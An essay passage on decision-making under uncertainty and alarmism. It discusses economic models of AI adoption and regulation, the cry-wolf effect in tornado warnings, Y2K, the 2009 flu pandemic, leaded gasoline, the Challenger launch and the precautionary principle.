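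Gans (2024) gives a mathematical version of this argument in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that some harms show up only when people use a technology. Suppose a year of use brings a benefit of 1, and there is a 40 percent chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. The first year then brings an average loss of 0.2. But widespread use during that year reveals whether the technology is harmful. People stop using it if it is, and otherwise gain another 1 in the second year, which adds 0.6 on average. The trial is therefore worthwhile despite the expected first-year loss, with an average gain of 0.4 over the two years.

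This result depends on people being able to stop using the technology. If they can't, they lose 0.2 a year on average, and with these numbers even a smaller trial is not worthwhile. But Gans finds that when the chance of harm is somewhat lower, a partial trial can be worthwhile even if nobody can undo it, because the information is worth more than the damage people would be stuck with.

Trial and error therefore works best when errors are small, visible and survivable. Commercial aviation mostly meets these conditions. A crash may kill hundreds of people, but everyone knows it has happened, investigators can usually find the cause, and airlines can then fix their other planes.

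Errors are much harder to see when harm is slow to appear. Suppose the number of people using a product doubles every year and the product makes people ill after five years. By the time the first users fall ill, 32 times as many people will be using it. Each of them may have been exposed for years before anyone knows there is a problem.

Wildavsky accepted that some errors are too large to learn from, and in *Searching for Safety* he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could lead to catastrophe, people would need to anticipate difficulties they could not recover from. Much of Wildavsky's disagreement with people who issue warnings is therefore about which dangers would be impossible to recover from.

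### When there may be no second try

A risk that looks small in any one year can become large if people keep taking it. A society that accepts a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster it cannot survive has a 63 percent chance of being destroyed within a century. Some proposals for AI would allow larger risks. Gan discusses one that would cap each leading company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at the cap for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent.

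Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a disaster that society survives but can't fully undo. In their model, a new technology such as AI makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to be very harmful, and some industries that adopt it can't switch back. In their main example, the chance that a disaster is coming is 20 percent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. The annual damage in each industry is between one and five times what it would produce with the technology.

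The chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. The best policy is to begin with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. The whole economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology if it raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Faster growth justifies more caution because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because the future gains are so large that a short delay matters less.

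These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, while Gans assumes that they learn by using it. If regulators could prevent misuse directly, faster adoption might be better. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge enormous uncertainty about the true values of the numbers in their example.

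People probably learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for this and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know how much a company is learning or how far its interests differ from society's. It finds that this policy is a speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period. The regulator sets each new cap using the latest evidence, and the company may go more slowly if it learns something worrying. This works only if the regulator can measure the expansion and enforce the cap, and a national speed limit would not restrain a rival country.

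The threshold formula is also hard to apply when nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. A one-in-100 chance of losing $100 billion adds $1 billion to the average loss. If a loss ten times larger is always 20 times less likely, the larger losses add $0.5 billion, $0.25 billion and so on, and the total never exceeds $2 billion. But if it is only five times less likely, they add $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion and so on, and the total grows without limit. Records of ordinary disasters can't show which pattern holds for disasters that have never happened.

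The economist Martin Weitzman made a more general version of this argument about climate change in 2009. He showed that, under certain assumptions about extreme outcomes and how much people dislike them, a society should be willing to pay almost anything to reduce the risk. He did not recommend doing so, but concluded that cost-benefit studies can be badly misleading if they leave out the extremes. Other economists objected that his result depended on his assumptions. It did, but choosing different assumptions also requires a judgment about events nobody has seen.

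### When the probabilities are guesses

If someone can invent both the probability and the size of a disaster, they can use the formula to justify anything. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000 trillion is an average loss of $1 billion, and nobody can prove that such a small probability is wrong. A critic can also invent a one-in-a-million chance that giving up the technology will leave humanity without something it needs to survive. The formula is then useless, because each side can cancel the other's number by making up a larger one.

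This is a good objection to a warning that depends entirely on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. It is weaker when the threshold is higher, because a decision rarely requires an exact probability. In the first example, the government needs to know only whether the danger is more than 2 percent likely. If careful estimates run from 5 to 20 percent, acting is better than doing nothing, whichever is right. If they run from 0.1 to 10 percent, acting could lose $0.95 billion or gain $4 billion on average, so the estimates don't settle whether to act.

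Gan uses a range in this way in a model of AI regulation. A regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months, without knowing how productive safety research will be. It can keep both promises only if the research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan's central estimate. The regulator therefore needs good reason to rule out anything lower, but doesn't need to know the exact productivity. This still involves guesswork, because Gan based the central estimate on judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, whose worked example has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed.

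The guesses can also be made less arbitrary. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one team write detailed scenarios of AI disasters while insurance underwriters separately estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a federal program asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive cesium across Atlanta. Spelling out each step of a disaster can expose implausible steps, so the exercise may lower estimates that are too high as well as raise those that are too low. Vivid details can also make a scenario seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely, which is a good reason to keep the writers and the underwriters apart.

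Even when the probability remains in dispute, a government can start with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse. In the earlier case where the danger, if real, has a 50 percent chance of striking within the year, acting at once is worth $1.5 billion and waiting is worth $1.2 billion. If a temporary limit on the riskiest uses cost $0.1 billion and halved the chance of disaster during the year of study, the average gain from waiting would rise to about $1.7 billion. Making the swine flu vaccine in 1976 but storing it, as some people proposed, would have been a similar compromise.

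Companies can take the same approach to adopting AI. *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a 2026 model of such decisions, favors small pilot projects in some circumstances because a company can learn from them what it could not learn by waiting. But this reasoning holds only when the possible harm is limited. A failed software pilot may cost a company little more than the pilot's budget, whereas a small experiment with a contagious organism could start an epidemic.

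Governments and companies can also decide in advance what they will do if particular evidence appears, which the swine flu program did not do. Carpenter and colleagues discuss Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then" commitments, under which a developer would shut down an AI model that showed a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. People who put the chance of such an ability appearing at 1 percent can agree on the commitment with people who put it at 30 percent, without first settling which estimate is right.

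The agreed evidence has to be something people can observe before serious harm occurs. If it is a number of deaths, the commitment only formalizes waiting for people to die. If it is a test result, someone has to run the test, preferably someone who doesn't stand to lose money from the result. The developer has to keep the commitment even when that becomes expensive. If a danger gives no sign before it causes harm, officials can rely only on their rough estimate of its probability.

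## When the disaster does not come

When no disaster follows a warning, people may pay less attention to the next one, which is called the cry-wolf effect. They may also mistake successful prevention for a false alarm, which is called the preparedness paradox. Most of the evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and people soon know whether the storm came.

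### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, allowing for tornado strength, warning time and other differences. Where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people and injured 14 to 32 percent more.

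That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, and areas with many false alarms may differ in ways they did not measure. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) compared a 2016 survey of about 4,000 residents of 12 southeastern states with the actual false-alarm rate in each person's county. On average, people guessed that 39 percent of local warnings were false, when the true figure was about 87 percent. Their guesses were unrelated to the true rates, and the true rates did not predict whether people said they had taken shelter or gathered supplies. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

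People did not seem very annoyed by false alarms either. They mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58 percent said a false alarm made them more likely to follow the next warning, although 38 percent said they would second-guess it.

These surveys relied on what people remembered and chose to report, and they could not include anyone killed by a tornado. They were also too imprecise to rule out a real effect. The results of two of the four are consistent with the odds of acting being about half as high in a county where every warning was false as in one where none was. An earlier survey of 804 people by Joseph Trainor and three colleagues also found that people's guesses about false alarm rates were unrelated to the true rates. Unlike the four surveys, however, it found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. *False Alarms and Missed Events*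 (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond.

The cry-wolf effect is probably real but modest for tornadoes, since many people still respond even when most warnings are false. It may be stronger when the alarm itself is faulty. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that residents of Carnation, Washington, which has sirens to warn of a dam failure, stopped evacuating after repeated false alarms.

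### Stating the probability

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested whether stating the probability works better than warning less often, which would miss more storms. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiment in detail. University students decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 of game money, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent.

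Most of the students got advice from a computer on when to salt. Some got it at a 10 percent chance of freezing, and others only at 20, 30 or 40 percent. Half of the advised students also saw the probability. All the groups had 18 freezing nights. The table shows how much each group trusted the forecasts, on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Chance of freezing that triggered the advice | Times the computer advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Trust with advice only | Trust with advice and probability |
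|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

Trust generally rose as false alarms became rarer. But students followed the advice less closely at the lowest trigger, 10 percent, probably because of the false alarms, and at the highest, 40 percent, probably because of the missed freezes. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the trigger from 20 to 30 percent removed 11 false alarms without clearly improving their trust, compliance or decisions.

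Stating the probability worked better. With the trigger at 20 percent, it made students more likely to follow the advice and reduced the average expected cost of their decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. Perfect play would have cost $920. Trust rose only slightly, from 2.49 to 2.74 across all the groups. Someone who hears there is a 25 percent chance of ice and then sees dry roads has little reason to think the forecast was wrong. The students were playing a game for small prizes, though, and people sheltering from a real tornado may respond differently.

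### One warning about a new technology

The average county in the southeastern surveys had about 12 tornado warnings in five years, all from the same agency and about the same danger, so residents could in principle learn how reliable the warnings were. But a warning about a new technology may be the only one its author gives, and it may include no date after which we could call it false.

A single failed warning should reduce our trust only a little. Suppose a careful warner is right 30 percent of the time and a careless one 3 percent, and we think the warner we are listening to is equally likely to be either. After one failed warning, the chance that the warner is careful falls from 50 to 42 percent. After ten in a row, it is about 4 percent. But the public may treat unrelated warnings as one long series, so that a toxicologist loses credibility because of an economist's mistake.

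False alarms about technology can also cost far more than false tornado warnings. A family that takes shelter loses part of an evening and is glad to find the house standing, but a company that has spent millions of dollars on a precaution may be less forgiving.

Perhaps the most important difference between tornado warnings and warnings about a technology is that sheltering has no effect on whether the tornado comes. If it doesn't come, the warning was a false alarm. Engineers who respond to a warning about a technology may remove the danger itself. This can lead to the preparedness paradox, in which a warning looks like a false alarm because people acted on it.

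### The year 2000 problem

In the 1960s computer storage was expensive, so programmers saved space by recording years with two digits. A program that stored 1965 as 65 could calculate ages correctly until the end of 1999, but would then read 00 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives the example of Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old American who was invited in 1992 to join a class of four-year-olds because records showed her year of birth as 88. The greater fear was that banks, power stations and telephone networks would all fail on the same night.

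Repairing a program could mean rewriting every date with a four-digit year. A cheaper method was to make the program treat, say, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Many companies bought new systems instead. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts United States spending at about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates range from $300 billion to $500 billion, but the evidence for them is poor.

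Engineers found serious faults by setting clocks forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear reactor shut down in a similar test the next year.

Some systems failed in 2000 anyway. The Pentagon lost satellite intelligence for about two and a half hours because of a faulty repair. A New York video store charged a customer $91,250 for supposedly keeping a film for 100 years. In the most harmful failure Thomas describes, a program used by nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them got wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and women at high risk were told they needed no further testing. But the Senate committee found no serious disruption anywhere. Within a week, some people were saying computer consultants had invented the whole problem, as Rankin (2000)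 noted in *Rankin On Thursday*.

### Countries that prepared little

The economist John Quiggin had argued before 2000 that most of the work on the Y2K bug was unnecessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he points to countries and firms that did much less. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and months before the deadline its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The United States and Australia prepared to withdraw embassy staff from countries they considered unready, but those countries had little trouble. The many small businesses and schools that had done nothing also had little trouble.

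Quiggin also observes that many organizations began their 2000 financial year during 1999 without any critical failure. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would come in 1999. By that estimate, 2000 should have had roughly twice as many failures as 1999, so no critical failures in 1999 implied none in 2000. He thinks most organizations should have repaired only their critical systems in advance and fixed the others if they failed.

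Defenders of the repairs have several replies, one of which is that the unprepared countries depended less on computers. Basil Logan, who led New Zealand's preparations, gave this answer when Barton reported a research firm's claim that countries had overspent. It may be a good answer for Vietnam or Bulgaria, but it is weak for Italy, where computers were widely used.

A better reply is that countries that started late benefited from the work of those that started early. Suppliers had already corrected much of their software, and the cost of repairing a line of code had fallen from a dollar or two to a few cents. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait too. Perhaps it could have, but if every country had waited, nobody would have developed the cheap tools.

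Italy had also prepared more than its reputation suggested, though less than the United States. Thomas quotes one set of estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The true gap was probably wider, since American organizations had done much of their work in earlier years.

Some failures may have gone unreported. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said people abroad were embarrassed to admit their problems. Embarrassed officials could hide a broken payroll system, but not a national blackout.

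Representative Stephen Horn argued that the Y2K spending must have been worthwhile because company directors would never have allowed such waste (Computerworld, *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K*, 2000). But the directors had reasons to overspend. Managers risked blame and a lawsuit if they repaired too little and something failed, but could say that the repairs had worked if they repaired too much.

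Both sides expected the calm in America, so it is weak evidence of who was right. The Senate committee thought repairs would prevent serious trouble, and Quiggin thought there was little to prevent. They disagreed about the countries that had not prepared, and Quiggin's forecast for those countries was better. The committee admitted that the lack of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

The warnings about chips inside machines such as elevators and pumps greatly overestimated the failure rate. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested that only 0.001 percent would. For one oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms, that meant probably no failures instead of 800 to 1,200. Individual faults could still matter, though. BP said that one error it found on its platforms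 justified its entire program.

The danger was therefore real, but much smaller than the most alarming predictions suggested. Repairs to large payment, benefit and hospital systems almost certainly prevented a good deal of harm. In a reply to Quiggin's later article *Y2K*, someone who had worked on such repairs guessed that without them Australia's welfare system might have left many people unpaid for hours or days. Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed repair. Checking fax machines and microwave ovens was mostly a waste. Nobody can say how much of the $300 billion to $500 billion went on each kind of work, because no government seriously studied it afterwards.

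Thomas complains that people now cite the episode as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. If he is right, a partly successful repair has made later warnings less believable, and the preparedness paradox has led to a cry-wolf effect. Thomas led the accounting firm Deloitte's international work on the problem, so he has an interest in calling the repair a success, just as Quiggin has an interest in having been right.

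### The 2009 pandemic

In April 2009 doctors in Mexico and the United States identified a new strain of H1N1 influenza, and on June 11 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Governments ordered large amounts of vaccine. France bought 94 million doses but vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. When the WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, far fewer than the number experts attribute to flu in an ordinary year.

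Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, accused drug companies of pushing the WHO into a false alarm. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticized the WHO for wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. The same month, journalists reported that some experts who had helped write the WHO's earlier advice on flu drugs had taken money from the manufacturers. Critics also noticed that shortly before declaring the pandemic, the WHO had edited a description of pandemics on its website to remove a reference to enormous numbers of deaths.

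An independent committee reviewed the WHO's response and reported in 2011. Its chairman was Harvey Fineberg, who had helped write the study of the 1976 swine flu program. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions. But it criticized the WHO for lacking a consistent way to describe how severe a pandemic was, for making its system of alert phases too complicated, and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. It also concluded that the world was poorly prepared for a severe pandemic.

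Confirmed deaths were a poor measure of the damage, because most people who die of flu never have a laboratory test. In 2012 researchers estimated that the virus had killed about 284,000 people in its first year, with a range of about 150,000 to 575,000. Most were under 65, whereas ordinary flu mainly kills older people. The WHO had also described the pandemic as moderate when declaring it, and said that most patients recovered fully. Its announcement therefore gives little support to the charge of exaggeration, but many people had learned to expect a catastrophe when they heard the word "pandemic".

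The preparedness paradox explains little of this case. In the United States, infections peaked before most of the vaccine arrived, so vaccination cannot be the main reason deaths stayed fairly low. The virus was milder than the one people had prepared for, and many older people already had some immunity.

Evidence is mixed on whether people trust warnings less after a predicted disaster does not come. In France, the share of high-risk people who had the seasonal flu vaccine fell from about 60 percent in the winter of 2009 to about 52 percent a year later, and it kept falling. In the United States, flu vaccination rose slightly. This suggests the French decline had more to do with France's own campaign and doubts about the vaccine's safety than with a general loss of trust in warnings.

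Criticism may also make the people who give warnings more hesitant. The WHO did not declare an international emergency over Ebola until August 2014, when more than 900 people had died, and some observers blamed the delay on the criticism it had received over the 2009 swine flu pandemic. But internal emails published by the Associated Press show officials worrying about angering the affected countries and harming their economies, so the earlier criticism was at most one reason.

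### Telling prevention from a false alarm

The most direct way to tell whether a precaution worked is to compare people who took it with similar people who did not. Italy was an imperfect comparison for Y2K because it differed from the United States and benefited from American repairs. A government could have done better by leaving a few hundred randomly chosen, unimportant office systems unrepaired and counting the failures. Even these systems would have benefited from repairs elsewhere, but the result would have shown whether the others were worth repairing. This is acceptable only when failure does little harm. Setting the clock forward on a spare machine can also show whether repairs are needed, but there is no equivalent test for a pandemic.

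Near misses can reveal a danger before it causes a disaster. On the last day of 1996, a leap-year error shut down an aluminum plant and damaged its equipment. A sister plant ran the same software, but its staff heard about the failure in time to switch to manual control. The damage at the first plant showed what this warning had prevented at the second, where an observer would have noticed nothing.

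A near-miss record is much more useful if it also counts the cases in which nothing went wrong. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers before 2000 and found that 83 used dates and that about three of these would have malfunctioned. Because Kraft recorded the total as well as the faults, other companies have a rough rate to compare with their own. People also have to decide in advance what a near miss means, because they may otherwise take it as reassurance. NASA came to treat foam strikes on the shuttle as proof that it could survive them.

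Predictions written down beforehand make it harder for everyone to claim they were right. Forrester, a research firm, predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations, according to Archives of IT. We can check that number, and nothing on that scale came to light. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Bennett as saying in June 1998 that he didn't know whether the Year 2000 problem would be a bump in the road or cause a worldwide recession. His statement was honest about his uncertainty, but almost no outcome could have contradicted it.

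Forecasters also have to say what will happen if nobody acts. Before January 2000, the US Department of Commerce wrote that the Y2K problem no longer seemed to threaten the economy, mainly because organizations had fixed their systems. Quiggin also expected little disruption, but for a different reason. To test which explanation was right, both the department and Quiggin would have had to predict how many unrepaired systems would fail and how badly, and someone would have had to count the failures in January. Australia's only official report on its A$12 billion effort was 17 pages long and did not compare the costs with the benefits.

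## Who has to prove what

Before 2000, many organizations treated a computer system as faulty until a test showed that it would work after the date change. But people assume that most new products are safe, and anyone who wants to restrict one has to supply evidence of danger. This duty to supply evidence is called the burden of proof, and many disputes about alarmism are about who should bear it. A critic who calls a warning alarmist because nobody has proved the danger assumes that the person giving the warning has to prove it. That person can reply that nobody has proved the product safe, and both statements may be true.

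### Two default rules

Most household goods fall under permissive rules, which allow a company to sell a product until someone shows that it is dangerous. New medicines fall under strict rules, so a company may not sell one until someone shows that it is safe. Legislators are now arguing over how much evidence of harm they need before restricting AI.

Suppose that regulators count 95 percent confidence as proof, and that scientists put the chance that a new solvent damages the liver at 30 percent. The permissive rule, which requires proof of danger, would allow the solvent because 30 percent is far short of 95. The strict rule, which requires proof of safety, would keep it off the market because the chance that it is safe is only 70 percent. Two regulators who agreed on every fact about the solvent could therefore make opposite decisions. The two rules lead to the same decision only when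 the chance of danger is above 95 percent or below 5 percent, and evidence about a new technology is rarely that clear.

Both rules lead to mistakes. If ten solvents have the same evidence against them and about three are harmful, the permissive rule leaves the harmful ones on sale, while the strict rule keeps the harmless ones from people who could use them.

### Leaded gasoline

In 1921, chemists at General Motors (GM) found that adding tetraethyl lead to gasoline prevented engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Carmakers could then build more powerful engines. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in October 1922 a chemist named William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. One of the service's directors advised against investigating. Rosner and Markowitz recount in *A 'Gift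 of God'?* that he thought a study might take a year and have little practical value, since ordinary use of the fuel should show whether it was dangerous. Thomas Midgley of GM admitted that the company had no experimental data, but was confident that lead would be undetectable in the average street. The fuel went on sale in February 1923.

In late October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey fell ill. Five of the 49 men died within days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms. Workers had also died at plants run by GM and DuPont. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel. The companies blamed careless workers and insisted that drivers were safe. They had no good evidence that drivers were safe, but the deaths did not prove them wrong, because the workers had handled the concentrated additive and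 the public would breathe only exhaust.

The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on May 20, 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive, described it as an "apparent gift of God" that would save oil. Alice Hamilton, one of the country's leading authorities on lead, said employers might control conditions in a factory, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government noticed.

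Robert Kehoe, a doctor who worked for the industry, promised that Ethyl would stop selling the fuel as soon as anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public. Until then, he argued, nobody should discard such a useful material "on the basis of opinion". A doctor who had treated some of the poisoned workers instead wanted companies to withhold the fuel until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Henderson wrote in a private letter that in the past the authorities had prohibited nothing "until it was proved to have killed a number of people". He hoped that in future they would demand proof that a substance was harmless before it came into general use.

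Most of the public health experts sided with Kehoe. They had seen no illness among drivers, they had heard that oil was running short, and they thought a ban without firm evidence would be unfair. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales should have been long enough for some poisonings to appear. But Henderson had warned about slow poisoning, which might take longer than that to appear.

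Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists examined 252 men in Ohio, of whom 134 drove or serviced cars that ran on leaded gasoline. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. Even if all 134 men had been healthy, the true rate of illness in such jobs could have been about 2 percent, and the study included no children. The committee knew its study was too short, warned that chronic disease might appear after longer use, and urged Congress to pay for more research. Congress never did, and the industry paid for it instead.

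The decision to allow sales is therefore easier to defend than what followed. Nobody in 1926 could show that exhaust was harming the public, and selling the fuel while independent scientists watched for harm would have been a reasonable compromise.

### Little reason to look

A company selling a product under a permissive rule has little to gain from studying its dangers. If the study finds no harm, the company goes on selling, and if it finds harm, the company may lose the product. Under a strict rule, the company can't sell the product without a study, so it has a reason to pay for one, but also a reason to design one that is unlikely to find harm.

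The lead industry paid for research in response to bans and bad publicity, but kept control of the results. GM paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust on animals, and a 1924 contract gave Ethyl the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case newspapers saw them. After 1926 the industry financed almost all American research on leaded gasoline for about 40 years, much of it at a laboratory that Kehoe directed. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, quotes Kehoe describing his laboratory as "the only source of new information" on safety standards for lead. Kehoe could ask critics for data knowing that hardly anyone else could collect it.

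Kehoe found lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that these men worked in a contaminated plant, he tested people in a village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too. But *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) points out that the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes. Comparing one exposed group with another hides most of the harm. If heavy exposure makes 12 people in 100 ill and moderate exposure makes 8 ill, the comparison shows only 4 extra cases, and the other 8 look natural.

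Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was using lead to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from the air and laboratory chemicals kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In a 1965 paper, he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people did before industry, and that city air held about 2,000 times as much as preindustrial air. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, recommended publishing it so that other scientists could demolish it.

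Patterson had shown that the typical amount of lead was far from natural, which removed the main reason for presuming it harmless, but he had not shown that it was making anyone ill. He later wrote that Ethyl had tried to buy him with research money, and that he then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Direct evidence of harm came mostly after the government began paying for research in the 1970s. In 1979 Needleman and his colleagues reported that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests.

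### The same evidence in court

By then, the burden of proof had shifted. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in stages. Ethyl and other companies sued, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm. In December 1974 a panel of judges set the rule aside, with one judge dissenting.

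The full D.C. Circuit then reconsidered the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town it never hits, so the EPA had to show only a significant risk. The EPA had collected no new evidence between the two rulings. The judges disagreed somewhat about how strong the studies were, but mainly about how much proof the law required.

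Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that the average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in 1976 and 3.2 in 1991. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of food cans during those years, but the reduction of lead in gasoline accounted for much of the fall. The health evidence was one reason for the switch to unleaded fuel, and catalytic converters were another. GM began fitting them to its cars to meet limits on other pollutants, and since lead ruins the converters, the new cars needed unleaded fuel regardless of lead's effects on health.

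Japan was the first country to ban leaded gasoline, though sources disagree on whether it did so in 1980 (National Geographic), 1983 (Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*), or 1986 (Our World in Data's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline*). The United States finished its phase-out in 1996 and the European Union in 2000. Algeria, the last country to sell the fuel for cars, stopped in July 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The number depends on modeling because doctors can't tell which heart attacks were due to lead, so anyone who waited for identifiable deaths among the public before acting could have waited indefinitely.

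### The night before Challenger

The burden of proof can also shift inside an organization without anyone announcing it. Before a shuttle launch, NASA's contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a conference call that NASA should not launch Challenger the next morning. The worst leak so far had occurred on the coldest previous launch, when the booster seals were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and the engineers wanted to wait until the seals were at least that warm.

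NASA managers objected that gas had also leaked on one of the warmest flights, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers took a break to confer, and one of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company approved the launch. Lund later told the presidential commission investigating the accident that they had tried and failed to prove that the booster would not work. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review.

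The evidence could not meet that standard, but it clearly showed that nobody had established that the launch was safe. All four earlier flights with seals at 63 degrees or colder had heat damage or leaks, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven with problems would have been about 1 in 300. Nobody presented the figures this way during the call, though the commission did afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

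The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers thought they were following ordinary procedure. Thiokol had approved every earlier flight and was suddenly proposing a temperature limit, so they questioned it as they would any new technical claim. If she is right, nobody chose to reverse the burden of proof. The managers assumed the launch would go ahead and expected the engineers to justify their objection. But the weather was new as well, since no shuttle had flown with seals nearly as cold as the engineers expected them to be the next morning.

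### Weak and strong precaution

Supporters of the precautionary principle agree that a lack of proof should not excuse delay, but they disagree about who should then have to prove what. Governments adopted a weak form of the principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", the declaration bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not specify who must supply the evidence, and a government can still decide that a measure costs too much.

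A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote a strong form of the precautionary principle in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference center in Wisconsin. Their statement calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. Unlike the Rio wording, it doesn't require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective. In 1925, health officials would still have had to argue under the Rio wording that banning leaded gasoline was worth the cost, whereas the Wingspread wording would have required Ethyl to show that the fuel was safe.

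Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that closes nuclear plants to avoid radiation may burn more coal, which also kills people. Keeping the plants open risks an accident, and closing half of them carries some of both dangers. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of these risks and overlook the others.

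Hayhurst had made much the same argument in a private letter in 1925. He agreed with a colleague that lead did not belong in the human body, but added that the same reasoning would apply to gasoline and to a "thousand and one other poisons". The alternatives to lead also carried risks. Midgley had promoted alcohol as an additive in 1921, before GM invested in lead. But London's main bus company had tested alcohol two years earlier in a mixture with benzene, which scientists later found to cause cancer.

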